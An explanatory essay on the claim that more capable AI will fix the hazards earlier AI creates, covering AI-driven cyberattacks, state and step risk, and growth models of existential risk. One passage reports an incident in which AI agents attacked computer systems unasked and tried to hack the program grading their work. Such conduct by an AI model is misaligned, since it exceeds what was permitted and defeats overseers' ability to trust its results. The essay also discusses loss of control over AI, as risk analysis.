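# The Argument That AI Eventually Fixes What It Breaks, and the Danger of the Transition

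## The argument and its premises

Many claims about the future of artificial intelligence rest on the argument that AI creates a new danger and more capable AI later fixes it, so the danger is limited to the period in between. This argument appears in debates over cybersecurity, pandemics, misinformation and the control of AI systems, and people have used it to support quite different policies.

The AI company Anthropic gave a clear example of this argument in April 2026, when it described Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with almost no human help. Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more than attackers once security reached a new equilibrium, because defenders would direct their resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code shipped. It said attackers might gain more in the short term if AI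 companies released the models carelessly, and that "the transitional period may be tumultuous regardless". It advised starting work on defense immediately.

Others in the security world accepted the outline. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says AI will favor the "defense eventually, probably", after what may be a few years of constant hacks. In Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, the policy writer Dean Ball, restating Anthropic's view, warned that the transition "could be a long and brutal storm".

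The same reasoning appears in three other fields. In alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, the claim is that stronger models make the research possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likens work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models a gold mine of insight. For pandemics, the claim is that AI will help malicious people build pathogens and will later help everyone else detect and treat them. The speakers in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast episode about the model, expect biology to follow cybersecurity before long. For misinformation, the claim is that AI makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce and will later make them just as easy to check.

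### Basic terms

Suppose someone discovers that a bent hairpin opens the most common front-door lock in the country. The trick is a *hazard*, a way of doing harm that has become possible or easy. (The hazards that matter here are those an AI capability creates.) A redesigned lock would be the *remedy*, whatever removes the hazard or makes it tolerable. A good engineer might design one in a week. *Deployment* is putting an existing remedy into use wherever people need it. Fitting the new lock to every door in the country could take years, since locksmiths are few and many householders will never hear of the problem.

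Meanwhile the trick spreads from its discoverer to ordinary burglars. The equivalent in AI is *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from the leading laboratories to everyone else. The *gap* starts when burglars can use the trick and ends when most doors have the new lock. A discoverer who keeps quiet delays the start of the gap, which can give locksmiths a head start. The *endpoint* is the lasting situation once the remedy is in place. It may be better than the old one, if the new lock resists everything burglars try, or worse, if they keep finding new tricks.

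A version of this happened in Britain in the early 1850s. TechNode Global recounts that a locksmith named Hobbs opened Chubb's Detector lock, the benchmark of secure British engineering, in twenty-five minutes. He then opened a reputedly unpickable lock from 1790, which took him fifty-one hours over sixteen days. Critics asked whether anyone should publish such weaknesses. Hobbs replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". He was arguing that the knowledge had already spread. If burglars already know a weakness, publishing it gives them no new advantage and only prompts lockmakers to start fixing it. Lockmakers did improve their products, but only after a disorienting period.

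Hobbs's defense fits Mythos Preview less well, because few attackers could do what the model did. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other companies would have similar models in six to eighteen months. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would catch up in finding bugs in about six months. A rival company had a similar model sooner than Graham predicted. By June, skeptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests.

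A remedy can also exist before the gap opens. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in encryption methods on which internet security relies. The flaws are mathematical and had been there all along, but AI had become able to find them. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" encryption standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the flaws, but a great many organizations still have to switch to them.

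### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A remedy for the hazard exists, and more capable AI can find it.
2. People deploy the remedy soon enough.
3. Once in place, the remedy stays ahead of new hazards.
4. Society can survive the damage done in the gap and repair it.
5. The AI systems and institutions that supply the remedy still work, and people have good reason to trust them.

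Software is the case that best supports premise 1. Someone who finds a bug usually also learns what to fix, so the same discovery can lead to an attack or a repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a program giving selected companies a model for defensive work, relies on the idea that the skills that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it good at finding and fixing flaws. This may not hold for other hazards, since knowing how to make a pathogen does not tell someone how to make a vaccine against it.

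Some optimists argue only that AI can find the remedy. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #2*, welcomed Mythos Preview as part of "the catalyst and the tools to fix it all". Having the tools supports premise 1 but doesn't settle premise 2. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects the fixes not to reach county water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts, small-town electric co-ops, and tens of thousands of other systems running software that nobody has time to patch. According to the Schneier essay, phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to update, but cars, electrical transformers and fridges often are not. Anthropic conceded in the Glasswing announcement that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months.

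Premise 3 concerns what happens after deployment, and Mowshowitz distinguishes three possible cases. In the first, sufficiently good analysis can make a piece of software secure for good, so the present trouble really is a transition. In the second, each new model can find a deeper level of flaw, so defenders must repeat the analysis with every generation. In the third, attackers win unless defenders keep a large and permanent advantage in resources, because attackers need to succeed only once and can concentrate on a single point. Mowshowitz presumes that reality is at least as bad as the second case. If he is right, the gap has no natural end, and a head start gives defenders more time but doesn't make them secure.

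How much damage society can absorb depends heavily on the kind of damage. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also quoted by Mowshowitz, guessed that releasing Mythos Preview for anyone to download in February 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, with a substantial chance of about a trillion. He stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert and had low confidence in this estimate. Losses on that scale would be terrible, but economies can recover from them. An *irrecoverable catastrophe*, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, would leave nobody able to apply a remedy. Premise 4 therefore fails if even one such event occurs in the gap.

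The last premise is easy to overlook because the other four take it for granted. Mowshowitz observes that, with Mythos Preview patching every major operating system and browser, the world's core technology is now "downstream of Claude". A defect in the repairer could then spread through the repairs. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Agents like these are poor candidates for unsupervised repair. The institutional half of the premise raises a separate worry about motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed the rules.

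The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 59 percent chance. The weakest premise also varies by case. For software, it is usually deployment. For pathogens, it is survival, because a vaccine can't help people who have already died. Misinformation can erode the public trust that its remedies depend on, and in alignment, the systems producing the repair may have the same fault it is meant to fix.

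### From a safe endpoint to a decision

If the premises hold, they support the factual conclusion that the endpoint is safe. It does not follow that developers should press on with more capable AI, though people often draw that practical conclusion.

Suppose the endpoint is perfectly safe for anyone who reaches it, and that pressing on gives an 80 percent chance of getting through the gap without an irrecoverable catastrophe, while a slower course gives 95 percent. Both courses lead to the same endpoint, so its safety is no reason to prefer either, and the choice depends entirely on what happens in the gap. If the two figures were reversed, the faster course would be better. Premise 4 does not make the inference valid, because it may hold on one course and fail on the other. Even if both courses are survivable, one may do far more damage on the way.

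"The endpoint is safe" does not imply "press on" without further premises. One candidate is that the remedy requires more capable AI, rather than more time, money or people to install it. Another is that faster progress will not create new hazards more quickly than people can deal with the old ones. A third is that slowing down is either futile, because rivals would carry on, or so harmful that the extra danger is worth accepting. Delay does cause harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

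Amodei's change of mind shows how much these additions matter. He thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By September 2026 he wanted developers to slow their progress so that risk prevention could keep up, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks well-directed AI systems will probably be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones, but he also calls for slowing down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

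He stops short of proposing a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They disagree largely about the length of the gap. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

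A policy of speed can start from the same hope. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic's actual strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then using its lead for alignment research. Amodei rejects any such reading, saying that his company's approach does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Even if the description were fair, the objection would matter, because such a plan needs time to stop and repair things later, and CA23 estimates that on present evidence the lead would be less than a month.

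People who broadly agreed about Mythos Preview's capabilities disagreed about how to release it. Anthropic limited access so that defenders could begin first. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, urged a general release, even if the model had to refuse too many cybersecurity requests, because developers learn much more about a model when it is generally available. This dispute was about how to handle the transition, so even complete confidence in the eventual outcome could not have resolved it.

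### Claims that resemble the argument

The belief that technology always solves the problems it creates sounds similar to the five-premise argument but is much broader. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, a commentary from the security firm TrustedSec, recalls how chip-and-PIN cards and better encryption made an older kind of payment fraud unprofitable, and concludes of AI-driven hacking that "the ecosystem will adapt. It always does." The payment example is fair because it includes a mechanism, the rising cost of attacks. But the claim that the ecosystem "always" adapts is weak, because a record of past recoveries contains only hazards that people survived and so cannot establish that they will survive a new kind. The five-premise argument makes no promise about technology in general, so its conclusion must be established separately for each hazard.

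The argument also differs from the judgment that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Large gains in medicine could outweigh a permanent worsening of cybersecurity, so the total could be positive even if no remedy ever arrived. Conversely, every hazard might eventually be remedied, but only after doing damage that exceeded all the benefits. Amodei objects to treating the matter as a single weighing of benefits against risks, as though the odds were fixed. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.

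The argument also differs from the claim that AI risk is small. Skeptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, some of whom Epoch AI reports on, doubt that there is much for AI to fix later. Someone who makes the argument accepts that the hazard is real and may think the next few years extremely dangerous. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, which is compatible with the risks being large today and with people making the wrong choices.

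## How danger adds up during a transition

Premise 4, that society can survive the gap, is a claim about probability. The risk in each month may look acceptably small but add up to a high chance that society doesn't survive the whole gap. Some of the danger may also come all at once when people make a change, instead of building up while they wait.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time people spend there. A *step risk* comes from making a particular change, and it does not grow merely because the change takes longer. Someone who lives under an unstable cliff faces a state risk that grows with every night they stay. If the only way out is to jump a ravine, the jump is a step risk, and waiting a week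 does not make it more dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls a step risk a transition risk.

EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* points out that a step risk gives no general reason either to hurry or to wait. Waiting a week before the jump helps only someone who spends the week practicing or building a bridge. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, therefore oversimplifies a little when he summarizes the practical lesson as meeting state risks as fast as possible and managing transition risks as sustainably as possible.

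According to the same entry, natural dangers such as asteroids are typically state risks, while some human-made dangers, which are the much larger group, look like step risks. The entry concludes that most of the danger to humanity comes from moving to new conditions. This does not strictly follow, because many human-made dangers are also state risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, threaten people for as long as governments keep them.

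AI creates both sorts of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company under regulation. In it, an AI system already in use is a state risk, because the longer people use it, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. Its size depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. Slowing down therefore spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A complete pause stops the steps while it lasts, but the state risk from existing systems continues.

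### From a yearly risk to a total

The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means the irrecoverable kind. Adding up the hazard rate over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe at some point in the period is then

1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. It is the chance of getting through.

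The formula is necessary because yearly risks do not simply add. Later years endanger only a civilization that has survived the earlier ones. A hazard rate of 1 percent a year for 200 years gives H = 2, which the formula converts to a risk of 86 percent. The correction hardly matters when H is small, but it grows with H. In Gan's example, 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a risk of about 11 percent. Gan also takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during an unrestrained rush to systems that outdo top human experts, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

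"Survivable" can now be defined exactly, in two senses. In the weak sense, a gap is survivable if exp(−H) is above zero, which is true of any gap that ends and in which the hazard rate stays finite. The word conveys very little in this sense, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through qualifies. In the useful sense, a gap is survivable if the chance of getting through meets a stated standard, such as 90 percent. That standard allows an H of about 0.105, which a civilization reaches in ten and a half years at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, or in about two years at 5 percent.

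The same sum applies to the endpoint. If the hazard rate stays fixed at any level above zero, H grows without limit and the chance of lasting survival falls to zero. To avoid this, the rate has to keep falling, fast enough that H stays finite. A rate that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade gives an H of only 0.14 over unlimited time, which leaves an 87 percent chance of never having a catastrophe. A rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so that each halving takes twice as long as the last, falls too slowly, and catastrophe is still certain eventually.

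### Trading time against the size of a step

If the gap lasts 20 years and the state risk is 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk is 18.1 percent. Over 10 years, it would be 9.5 percent.

The transition may also include one dangerous step, such as the first use of an AI system that can supply the remedy. People must survive both the waiting and the step, so the two chances of survival multiply. If the step has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the overall chance of survival on the slow path is 0.819 × 0.9, or 73.7 percent. On a path twice as fast with an equally safe step, it would be 81.4 percent.

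Moving faster may make the step more dangerous, though, because people have less time to test the system and learn how to build it well. The fast path does better only if its step risk stays below about 18.6 percent. At that level, the extra risk cancels the benefit of saving ten years.

That limit depends heavily on the yearly risk:

| State risk per year | Survival, 20 years and a 10% step | Survival, 10 years and a 10% step | Highest step risk at which the 10-year path is still better |
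|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 73.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| 5% | 33.1% | 54.6% | 45.4% |

If the world is very dangerous, almost any way out is worth taking quickly, but if it is fairly safe, haste that raises the step risk from just 10 to 11 percent does more harm than good. People who agree entirely about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about haste because they disagree about other dangers, such as the chance of nuclear war.

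People can also reduce the step risk. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard from every later system. In one of Gan's scenarios, the last and strongest system, without protection, is about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1 percent a month would allow, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months when the company devotes all its computing power to safety, the research takes at least 17 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes almost three years. Nobody has measured how productive it is, so nobody knows how much a year of waiting would reduce the danger.

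### Which danger to face first

Bostrom applied the distinction to the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would bring one very large step risk. But a superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from asteroids, wars, engineered diseases and other dangerous inventions. Advanced biotechnology or nanotechnology would do little in return to make superintelligence safe. So, other things being equal, Bostrom would prefer that humanity reach superintelligence before those technologies.

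Suppose superintelligence carries a step risk of 20 percent and some other technology a step risk of 10 percent. If the other technology comes first, people's chance of surviving both steps is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first and makes the other technology harmless, they face only one step and their chance is 80 percent. The advantage disappears if putting superintelligence first raises its own step risk to 28 percent or more, or if superintelligence doesn't reduce the danger from the other technology.

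This is the fix-it-later argument on the largest scale, with superintelligence as a single remedy for many hazards. It doesn't imply that people should hurry. Bostrom thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, a big reason was that he judged the state risk of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, which is in effect the case in the top row of the table.

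The notes include an objection to that judgment from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but see no sign that a civilization has spread from any of them. Some stage between a lifeless planet and a civilization that visibly colonizes space must therefore be almost impossible to get past. This stage is called the Great Filter. If it lies in humanity's future, something usually destroys civilizations at about this point. Runaway AI is an unlikely cause, because an AI that overthrew its makers and spread through space would be just as visible as they would have been. The cause would have to be something else, possibly something that comes before AI, and waiting would be more dangerous than Bostrom supposed.

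Readers in the group objected that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which suggests that the filter is a stage humanity has already passed, such as the origin of life. They added that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread to other stars. The lack of any sign of other civilizations is a reason to be less confident that the state risk is low, but it doesn't give a better estimate of that risk.

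### Why faster growth might be safer

Economists have worked out in more detail how moving faster could make people safer. The best-known attempt is *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner began as a student and later rewrote with the economist Philip Trammell. "Existential risk" means the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss. The paper has changed a good deal between versions, so criticisms of one version may not apply to the next.

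In the first draft, Aschenbrenner (2019), *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate depends on how much the world consumes and how much it spends on safety:

hazard rate = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety^β

The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β (beta) measures how strongly safety spending reduces it. If ε is larger than β and people always devote the same share of their resources to safety, the hazard rate grows with the economy, making an eventual catastrophe certain. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and extra years of life more, so they shift resources to safety, and the hazard rate can rise for a while and then fall. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some have also found it in models of pollution. If ε is too far above β and research yields diminishing results too quickly, even this shift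 cannot prevent an eventual catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, kept the inverted U and its surprising conclusion that faster growth raises the danger at first but improves the odds of surviving in the long run. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the reasoning. A sufficiently rich world would spend much more on safety, and every year before then carries some risk of destruction, so getting rich sooner may be better even if each of those years is more dangerous.

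Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model around technology. They start by assuming no safety policy. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and the world passes through the levels in order. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there, added up over all the levels. If the world moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at every level, and cumulative hazard halves. Provided that danger eventually fades, the speedup therefore lowers the total risk, even though people living through it would see danger rise sooner and might think it had made them less safe.

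If the hazard never fades, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster for a while doesn't lower the chance of long-run survival. Stopping is much worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might drop sharply, but people would have to repeat the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

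So far nothing in the model makes the danger fade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add wealth, which gives faster growth another way to reduce the total. Let A be the level of technology, which also sets how much the world could consume, and let x be the share of that amount it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, through spending or by banning risky products. The hazard rate becomes

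δ = constant × A^α × x^β

with β greater than α (alpha), and both above zero. Better technology always raises the danger if x stays the same. Because β is greater than α, though, a society that held its consumption steady and devoted all further growth to safety would get safer.

An imagined planner then chooses x to balance consumption now against survival. At first the planner gives up no consumption, because people are poor and the future is worth relatively little to them. The hazard rate therefore rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more consumption, and the hazard rate falls. The prospect of faster growth can make people more careful even before they are richer, because they have a better future to lose.

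Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and lasting survival is possible. If γ is 1, it falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, which is too slow for lasting survival. If γ is below 1, it levels off above zero and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

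The simulation begins in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain. In the terms of the worked example above, an added step risk of a little over 1 percent from the leap itself would cancel it. The simulation uses round numbers, chosen partly to make a clear graph, so the exact figure isn't reliable. But it shows that the effect can go in the expected direction and still be too small to settle a decision about a technology as risky as AI.

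### Where the result breaks down

The gain from moving faster depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which technology raises the hazard rate, while safety tools and policies reduce it on a schedule that faster technology doesn't change. If technology grows roughly with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard H is 2 in their example, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows with time raised to the power 1.5, the safety measures never catch up, H is infinite, and survival is impossible.

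AI may well resemble this case. Aschenbrenner announced his first draft in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), where a commenter, riceissa, raised an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky holds that building unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than building safe AI. An economy with more researchers and computers would then speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work. Another commenter, Alex HT, replied only that the model does not cover anything so specific. riceissa also cited Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to work on safety. Alex HT answered that the resources spent on safety matter more than the time available, and that extra time would not necessarily help a poor and reckless world.

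The result also weakens when the danger comes from developing technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time it lasts, so the total hazard stays the same. Bostrom has compared this to drawing balls from an urn in which some may be fatal. Drawing them sooner does not change how many are fatal. Speed still reduces the total hazard if ζ is below 1, but increases it if ζ is above 1, because running several experiments at once is then more dangerous than running them in sequence.

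A good safety policy can make speed helpful in more cases, because greater danger at any one time prompts greater precautions, and some precautions cover many experiments at once. The same wastewater monitoring for new diseases protects against one risky laboratory or fifty, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to shared precautions, and they leave the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

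A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the argument for moving quickly probably fails if the peak risk from human-level AI is high enough, because there would then be good reason not to approach it quickly. The commenter would rather lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety, without slowing growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the height of the peak makes no difference, because all of the danger is state risk and a quick crossing is always safer. The height matters if crossing quickly raises the peak, or if there is a cheaper way to lower it. Alex HT noted that Aschenbrenner's graphs covered centuries, and that the later benefits of wealth would never arrive if AI destroyed humanity within 50 or 100 years.

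### The safest speed

The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* examined whether speeding up technological growth reduces risk, and found that it typically does. The December 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines which rate of technological growth minimizes total risk, and finds that this rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Until growth reaches that rate, speeding it up can increase both consumption and safety, but beyond that rate the two conflict.

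A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, explains why there can be a safest speed. Moving faster reduces state risk, but it also increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The sum of the two risks is then lowest somewhere between a standstill and an extreme rush. If there is any state risk, the safest speed is above zero.

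In the earlier example, the state risk is 1 percent a year and the step risk is 10 percent when the transition takes 20 years. If going twice as fast doubles the cumulative hazard of the step, cutting the transition to 10 years raises the step risk to 19 percent and lowers the chance of survival from 73.7 to 73.3 percent. The chance of survival is highest, at 74.8 percent, when the transition takes about 14 and a half years. If the state risk were only 0.1 percent a year, the best transition would take about 46 years.

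2PM draws a much stronger conclusion, that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The passage it quotes does not support that. If the safest speed is above zero, then stopping forever is not the safest choice, but the safest speed may still be slower than the present one, and exceeding it adds to the danger. The result also has little bearing on a temporary pause in one technology, because it compares rates of growth for technology as a whole.

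Finding the safest speed requires an estimate of how much danger would remain if growth stopped, and estimates differ. In the discussion under leopold's post, riceissa started from Ord's estimate of about a 19 percent chance of a human-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. They suggested that stopping growth now would remove most of that risk, leaving perhaps 0.3 to 4 percent, because most of it comes from AI and other things that people have not built yet. Trammell replied that most of today's danger comes from existing things such as nuclear stockpiles, so if the current hazard rate were 1 percent a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent.

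The two figures do not conflict, because Trammell compared the danger today with and without growth, while riceissa compared a whole century with and without it. At a risk of 1 percent a century, a world that stood still would take about 21 centuries to accumulate the risk that Ord expects in one. A stop of a few decades would add little state risk, but a permanent one would eventually be fatal. A stop that only postponed the dangerous century would not reduce that century's risks unless people used the time to do so.

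### Rivalry

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner decides for the whole world. Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, thinks this assumes away "approximately all of the problem", according to a criticism that the forum user Buck quoted under leopold's post. In his view, if humanity made its choices collectively, it would spend nothing on setting off nuclear bombs and would have no arsenals. It would have learned enough from SARS to stop COVID-19 at the start. As dangerous AI came closer, no company or government would feel pressure to put everyone else at risk.

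Shulman argues that in the real world, even the largest country bears only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it gains only a small part of the benefit from preventing one. Politicians think about their terms in office. Governments build dangerous weapons because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and that fear does not go away when their citizens get richer. People could have both high consumption and very low risk if they solved these problems of conflict and bargaining, but otherwise further wealth may pay for a faster arms race.

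The objection is strongest against the claim that wealth will make the world careful. It does less damage to the simpler point that less time at a dangerous level means less danger there. That point holds however badly governments behave, but only if the danger eventually fades, and Shulman's argument removes the model's reason for expecting it to fade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that they assume optimal policy and that a policy failure could make slower growth safer, but they say the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Shulman thinks such a failure is the normal condition of the world. Nuclear arsenals have lasted through decades of rising wealth, which is at least some evidence for his view.

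A technical fix for a dangerous AI system does little good if each company expects its rivals to skip it. For the fix-it-later argument to hold, the remedy would also have to include an agreement and a way of checking that everyone keeps it, and more capable AI does not automatically bring either.

### The time of perils

The claim that only the transition is dangerous is a version of the older "time of perils" idea that danger is unusually high now and will fall permanently if humanity survives this period. Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit held versions of it. Ord likens the present to a narrow ledge on a cliff face and told Fitch that he believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face.

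The value of removing this century's risk depends heavily on whether the danger later falls. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, forever. Humanity would then survive about four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. But if the risk fell to 0.1 percent in every later century, removing this century's 20 percent would add about 200 centuries.

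The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this contrast in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing danger is less valuable the more dangerous the world is, because a world that stays dangerous has little future to protect. To avoid that conclusion, people who believe risk is high now must also believe that it will not last, and he finds that they have mostly asserted this without much argument.

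According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's inverted U the best argument its supporters have. But he objects that the early model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society can decide to consume less of something harmful, but it is much harder to see why getting richer would protect it from knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

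Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers this, and it does in part. Technology now raises the hazard rate directly, even when consumption stays the same. The danger still falls in the end because they assume β is greater than α, which means that a society willing to pay for safety can always buy it faster than technology creates danger. They make this assumption because, if it were false, only a collapse in consumption could save humanity, and the speed of growth would not affect its chances. That explains why the other case is not worth modeling, but it is not evidence that β is actually greater than α.

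Thorstad's criticism means that people who claim later AI will fix what earlier AI breaks must name, for each hazard, a mechanism that lowers the danger and keeps it low. The criticism does not refute their claim.

### When people would rather not take the step

Another economic model gives much more reason for caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider an economy in which AI takes over. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In their most hopeful scenario, an AI that shares human aims runs a fully automated economy and makes people as well off as possible. They compare this with several scenarios in which things go wrong. That could happen if the AI's objective conflicted with human needs and it took energy or computing power that people depended on, even if it were neither hostile nor conscious.

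Growiec and Prettner then ask what a typical person would choose after weighing the wealth against the chance of extinction. That person would devote substantial resources to reducing the risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop such AI. They conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low.

Growiec and Prettner differ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly because they ask a different question. Growiec and Prettner ask what someone would choose to do about a single technology that could bring enormous wealth but could also cause extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology as a whole should advance, and they accept that holding back some dangerous technologies while promoting protective ones may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace. For example, a world could decline to build transformative AI while continuing to improve its vaccines.

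Declining to take the step also carries risk if a well-behaved AI would have removed other dangers. A 10 percent step risk equals the total risk from ten and a half years of a 1 percent annual state risk, or 105 years of a 0.1 percent one. If AI would have ended that state risk and nothing else will, refusing for longer than that leaves people in more danger than the step would have.

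## Whether defense wins in the end

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that safety can outpace danger. For any particular hazard, this depends on whether more capable AI can find a remedy (premise 1) and whether the remedy stays ahead of new hazards (premise 3). Scholars of conflict study a similar question called the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to beat a defender who spends a given amount.

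People often quote the balance as a fixed ratio. If an invader needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which may be false. A wall along half of a country's border offers little protection, because invaders can go around it. If the country spends twice as much and closes the gap, the wall becomes far more than twice as hard to overcome. The balance can therefore shift even if both sides increase their spending by the same proportion.

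This matters for AI because better tools work much like bigger budgets. A program that doubles the number of software flaws a person finds in an hour is like adding a second person to the search. If attackers and defenders both get the program, both double their effective effort, but one side may still benefit more.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a *contest success function*, F(A, D), which gives an attacker's expected success after investing A against a defender who invests D. They then raise A and D in the same proportion and see whether the attacker does better or worse. In both of the conflicts they model in detail, the attacker's expected success first rises and then falls as the investments grow.

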